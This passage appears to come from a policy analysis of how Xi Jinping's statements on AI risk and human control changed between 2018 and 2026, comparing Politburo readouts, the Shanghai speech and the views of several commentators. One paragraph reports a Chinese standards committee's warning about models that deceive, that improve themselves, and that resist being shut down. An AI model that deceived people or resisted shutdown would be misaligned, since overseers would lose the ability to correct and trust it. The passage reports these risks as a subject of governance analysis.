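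The same swings have delayed a general AI law. All three sets of rules are departmental regulations, which rank below a law passed by the legislature, and each covers only certain uses of AI. Interest in a single national law grew during the crackdown, and in July 2023 Sheehan still expected one in the years ahead. Two years later, Singer and Sheehan reported that the government had put the law off and was adding to the existing rules piece by piece. One addition, adopted in March 2025, requires providers to label AI-generated content.

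The Plan set 2025 as the deadline for a first system of AI laws. In April 2025, Xi again asked for new AI laws, according to CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo*. As of July 2025, China had a growing body of binding AI rules but no general AI law, though this may have changed by the end of 2026.

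## How had Xi's message on AI risk changed by 2026?

Xi asked for new AI laws at the Politburo's second study session on AI, on 25 April 2025. He still spoke mostly about growth and technology, but he called the risks "unprecedented" and named systems for dealing with them. In July 2026 he went further in a speech in Shanghai, saying that AI had to stay under human control and that the world had to guard against "loss of control". In the public record, he has used this stronger language almost only with audiences that included foreigners.

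### The second study session

The party probably chose the subject because DeepSeek's models had caught the attention of China's top leaders that winter. ChinaTalk points out that three months of preparation starting in January would have led to a session in April. The table compares CSET's translation of Xinhua's readout with the readout from 2018.

| | 31 October 2018 | 25 April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
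| Subject | The state and trends of AI development | Strengthening AI's development and supervision |
| Lecturer | Gao Wen, Peking University | Zheng Nanning, Xi'an Jiaotong University |
| Technology goals | Basic theory; core technologies, none of them named | Basic theory; high-end chips; foundational software; AI for scientific research |
| Space given to risk | About 75 of 1,100 words | About 75 of 700 words |
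| Xi's word for the risks | "Potential" | "Unprecedented" |
| Measures | Risk analysis; research on legal, ethical and social issues; laws and ethical principles | Faster work on laws, policies and ethical criteria; technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response |
| Standard for AI | Secure, reliable, and controllable | The same |
| International cooperation | Not mentioned | Help for poorer countries; global rules and standards |

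The passage on risk was no longer than in 2018, and it took up a larger share of the text only because the rest had shrunk. But supervision was now part of the session's official subject. Xi also raised it in his opening remarks, before he discussed chips or data, whereas in 2018 he had left risk almost to the end.

By 2025 the United States and its allies had been restricting China's access to advanced chips for more than two years. Xi now wanted domestic chips and basic software that were independent and controllable (自主可控), as he had asked of supply chains in 2020. He repeated the three adjectives he had used for AI in 2018, but this time he did not mention national security in the passage on risk, so the 2025 wording is harder to read as a concern only for state security. He also no longer asked for more AI in public security.

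Like Gao, Zheng specializes in computer vision. He has called AI a double-edged sword and wants philosophers and lawyers to help with its risks. The ChinaTalk writer compares both lecturers to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, AI pioneers who warn that it could cause a catastrophe. The comparison seems too strong for Zheng. According to AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, he has rarely talked in public about the development of large models, which is what most worries Hinton and Bengio.

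Xi ended with international cooperation. He said AI could be an "international public good", offered to help the Global South build up its technology, and wanted global rules and standards soon. He had made similar offers to foreigners in his 2018 letter to the Shanghai conference, and was now giving the Politburo the same message.

### How much had changed?

In DigiChina's forum on the session, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment called the remark about unprecedented risks Xi's most direct acknowledgment of AI safety concerns so far. He took the list of measures as a sign of "imminent regulatory action". He also traced the phrase "public good" to international statements on AI safety, such as one that Chinese and Western scientists issued in Venice in 2024.

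The ChinaTalk writer agrees that Xi may have picked up the term from scientists, but notes that they had applied it to AI safety, while Xi applied it to AI itself. The objection is sound, because Xi immediately went on to talk about technology for poorer countries, where Chinese companies hope to find users.

Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how little had changed. The technology was very different from that of 2018, yet the readout contains nothing about generative AI, large language models, AI agents or artificial general intelligence. She thought the choice of Zheng, whom she called an "old-school" researcher, also suggested that the Politburo had no special interest in these developments. She thought the leaders were aware of them, though, since Chinese regulators had been writing rules for generative AI.

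Wagner and Zhou of Concordia AI accepted that the word "unprecedented" was new and that the measures were unusually specific, but they thought Xi had amplified existing policy without redirecting it. Ethics guidelines from 2021 and a national emergency plan revised in February 2025 already included similar mechanisms. The agencies that write AI standards also had detailed work plans, so Xi's words might not speed them up. Xi gave no example of a risk, and Wagner and Zhou thought it plausible but unconfirmed that the Politburo had discussed the most extreme ones.

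Paul Triolo, another contributor, did not discuss the risk passage. He thought the passage on chips was the important one, and he read it as a direct response to American policy.

The strongest evidence for continuity comes from July 2024, when the party's Central Committee held its Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy about every five years. NPC Observer's *The NPC and the 2024 Third Plenum Decision* (2024) reports that the committee adopted a decision on reform on 18 July and the party published it three days later. One clause called on China to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) treats the decision as proof that AI safety had moved rapidly up the party's agenda.

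Sheehan concluded from the clause's placement that the party meant large-scale threats to the public, not politically sensitive content. The Central Committee had put the clause in a subsection on public safety, along with disaster relief, food and drug safety, and biosecurity, and had dealt with AI-generated content elsewhere. It was less clear which threats the party meant. An official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and international relations, while an article in People's Daily called for research on "frontier safety technology" for large models.

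The same subsection called for monitoring, early warning and risk control in biosecurity. The measures Xi listed nine months later look much like these, applied to AI. In January 2019 he had also asked for an early-warning system for science and technology, so the idea was not new to him. Both precedents support Wagner and Zhou's view.

Singer was right that Xi had become more direct, but the regulation he expected came slowly, at least for the most capable models. In July 2026, Xiaomeng Lu of the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group wrote in another DigiChina forum that China still imposed only "modest requirements" on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots.

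### Who should control AI

In 2018 Xi had asked for controllable AI without saying who should control it. In September 2021 the science ministry's committee of AI governance experts, which had written the 2019 Principles, answered that question in a set of Ethical Norms, translated in CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021). The committee wrote that people should have the right to refuse an AI service, stop using it and shut the system down. It added: "Ensure that AI is always under human control."

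Sheehan calls this the first hint that fears about the most advanced AI had entered Chinese policy, since human control is central to researchers who worry about extreme risks. But the sentence follows a list of the rights of people using AI products, so the committee may mainly have been thinking of ordinary users and their choices. The committee also set no penalties for breaking the Norms.

Chinese diplomats then raised the theme abroad. In July 2023 Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people had to be able to press the stop button. In October Xi introduced the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's proposal for international rules. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' official English text, *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), says developers should make AI more predictable and "ensure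 that AI always remains under human control". Xi had now endorsed the phrase, but in a document for other governments that also criticized "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures", an apparent reference to American export controls.

His most concrete commitment to human control also came in diplomacy, when he and President Joe Biden agreed in November 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons.

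Xi's published remarks to party officials were different, and the phrase "human control" is not in the Third Plenum's clause on AI safety or in the readout of the 2025 session. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, says that Xi warned of "loss of control" at a Politburo session in January 2026, while discussing future technologies in general. Xinhua's readout, translated in CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026), contains only a milder request to "guard against related risks". Arcesati may have seen a fuller text of the speech, in which case Xi has been franker with the party than the readouts suggest.

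On 8 July 2026, Xi spoke to about 4,300 scientists and officials in Beijing. Hubei Daily (2026) printed the full speech, in which ethics and safety are the last of six points. Xi said that AI and other frontier technologies were increasingly proving to be a "double-edged sword". He again asked for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, this time for science and technology as a whole. *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026), a briefing by the consultancy Trivium China, interpreted his remarks as a shift from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong". That interpretation relies heavily on one phrase, though Xi was indeed describing dangers that people could already see. He did not mention human control or the loss of it.

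### The Shanghai speech

Nine days later Xi gave the keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In that speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) asked "how to get along with thinking machines" and how to ensure security when algorithms take part in decisions. The Chinese government published the full text, so outsiders did not have to rely on a summary, as they usually do.

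He made four main points, one of them about risk. He said AI should be "a trusted tool for humanity" and countries should take its "inherent and secondary risks" seriously. He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent abuse and "ensure that AI is always under human control". In the same paragraph he opposed "overstretching the national security concept", a complaint that could apply to American restrictions on technology for China.

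Later he said China was improving its rules to keep AI safe. The official English version uses "safe, secure and controllable", but the Chinese text in People's Daily uses the same three adjectives as in 2018. Near the end he said that because AI was advancing so quickly, "we must" keep its oversight precise and "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

Xi had already given the Politburo the same list of measures in 2025, and the principle of human control came from the 2023 Initiative, but the warning about loss of control was new. Arcesati believes this was the first time Xi was known to have applied the idea to AI specifically.

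She doubts he meant what Western safety researchers usually mean, namely a highly capable system that pursues its own goals against people's wishes. An essay in the party's main theory journal, published the day before the speech, suggested a broader idea of human control that included preserving people's judgment and power. But she thinks the word "inherent" might show concern about flaws in the models themselves.

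The conference's official statement, which People's Daily printed beside the speech, supports her on "inherent". In the section on AI agents, the organisers called for better "inherent" safety and for measures against "secondary" risks from the agents' use. Xi used the same two Chinese terms in his speech, so he was probably distinguishing faults in AI systems from the harm that people do with them. The organisers were more specific than Xi, naming threats to finance, electricity, communications and transport and saying that leading companies should build guardrails into their models.

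It is unclear from the speech what Xi meant by "loss of control", but Chinese technical officials soon described dangers like those Western researchers fear. In September 2026 the national committee for cybersecurity standards warned that AI was showing signs of improving itself and might develop beyond human control. It listed deception by models as a risk and discussed reports of systems that resisted being shut down. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that warns of human extinction from AI, quotes both the committee and Xi in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).

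### Party officials and foreign audiences

MIRI presents Xi's speech as evidence that China is willing to coordinate with other countries on AI. This has some basis, since Xi asked for a global framework and has raised the subject repeatedly. But MIRI was collecting encouraging statements, and it left out his complaint about national security, which directly followed the words on human control that it quotes. Xi was asking for both cooperation on safety and an end to restrictions on China.

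In Shanghai, Xi also celebrated a new international AI organisation based in the city and offered developing countries 5,000 places on training courses. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, thinks much of this was meant for those countries rather than Washington. Xiaomeng Lu argues that as Chinese models approach the frontier, China's leaders have more reason to share foreign concerns about safety, because doing so helps them lead and win users abroad. She leaves open whether the new emphasis is "strategic or opportunistic".

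When Xi speaks to party officials, by contrast, he is giving instructions. His requests in 2025 for faster legislation and for warning systems are therefore better evidence of what he wanted the government to do than anything he has told foreigners about human control of AI. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China nevertheless expects the Shanghai speech to lead to changes at home, probably more testing of models before release and stricter rules on what companies can publish.

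The two audiences also overlap. Chinese officials could read the whole Shanghai speech in People's Daily, including the sentence on loss of control. Foreigners who relied on the summary by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), would have missed that sentence, which the ministry left out while keeping the one on human control. The ministry may only have been saving space, but it evidently did not consider the warning one of the speech's main points.

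Xi kept using the milder phrase with the United States. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that he urged AI safeguards at the White House on 24 September, while President Trump resisted them. According to China's account of their talks in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi again said that the two countries should keep AI under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) also reported this.
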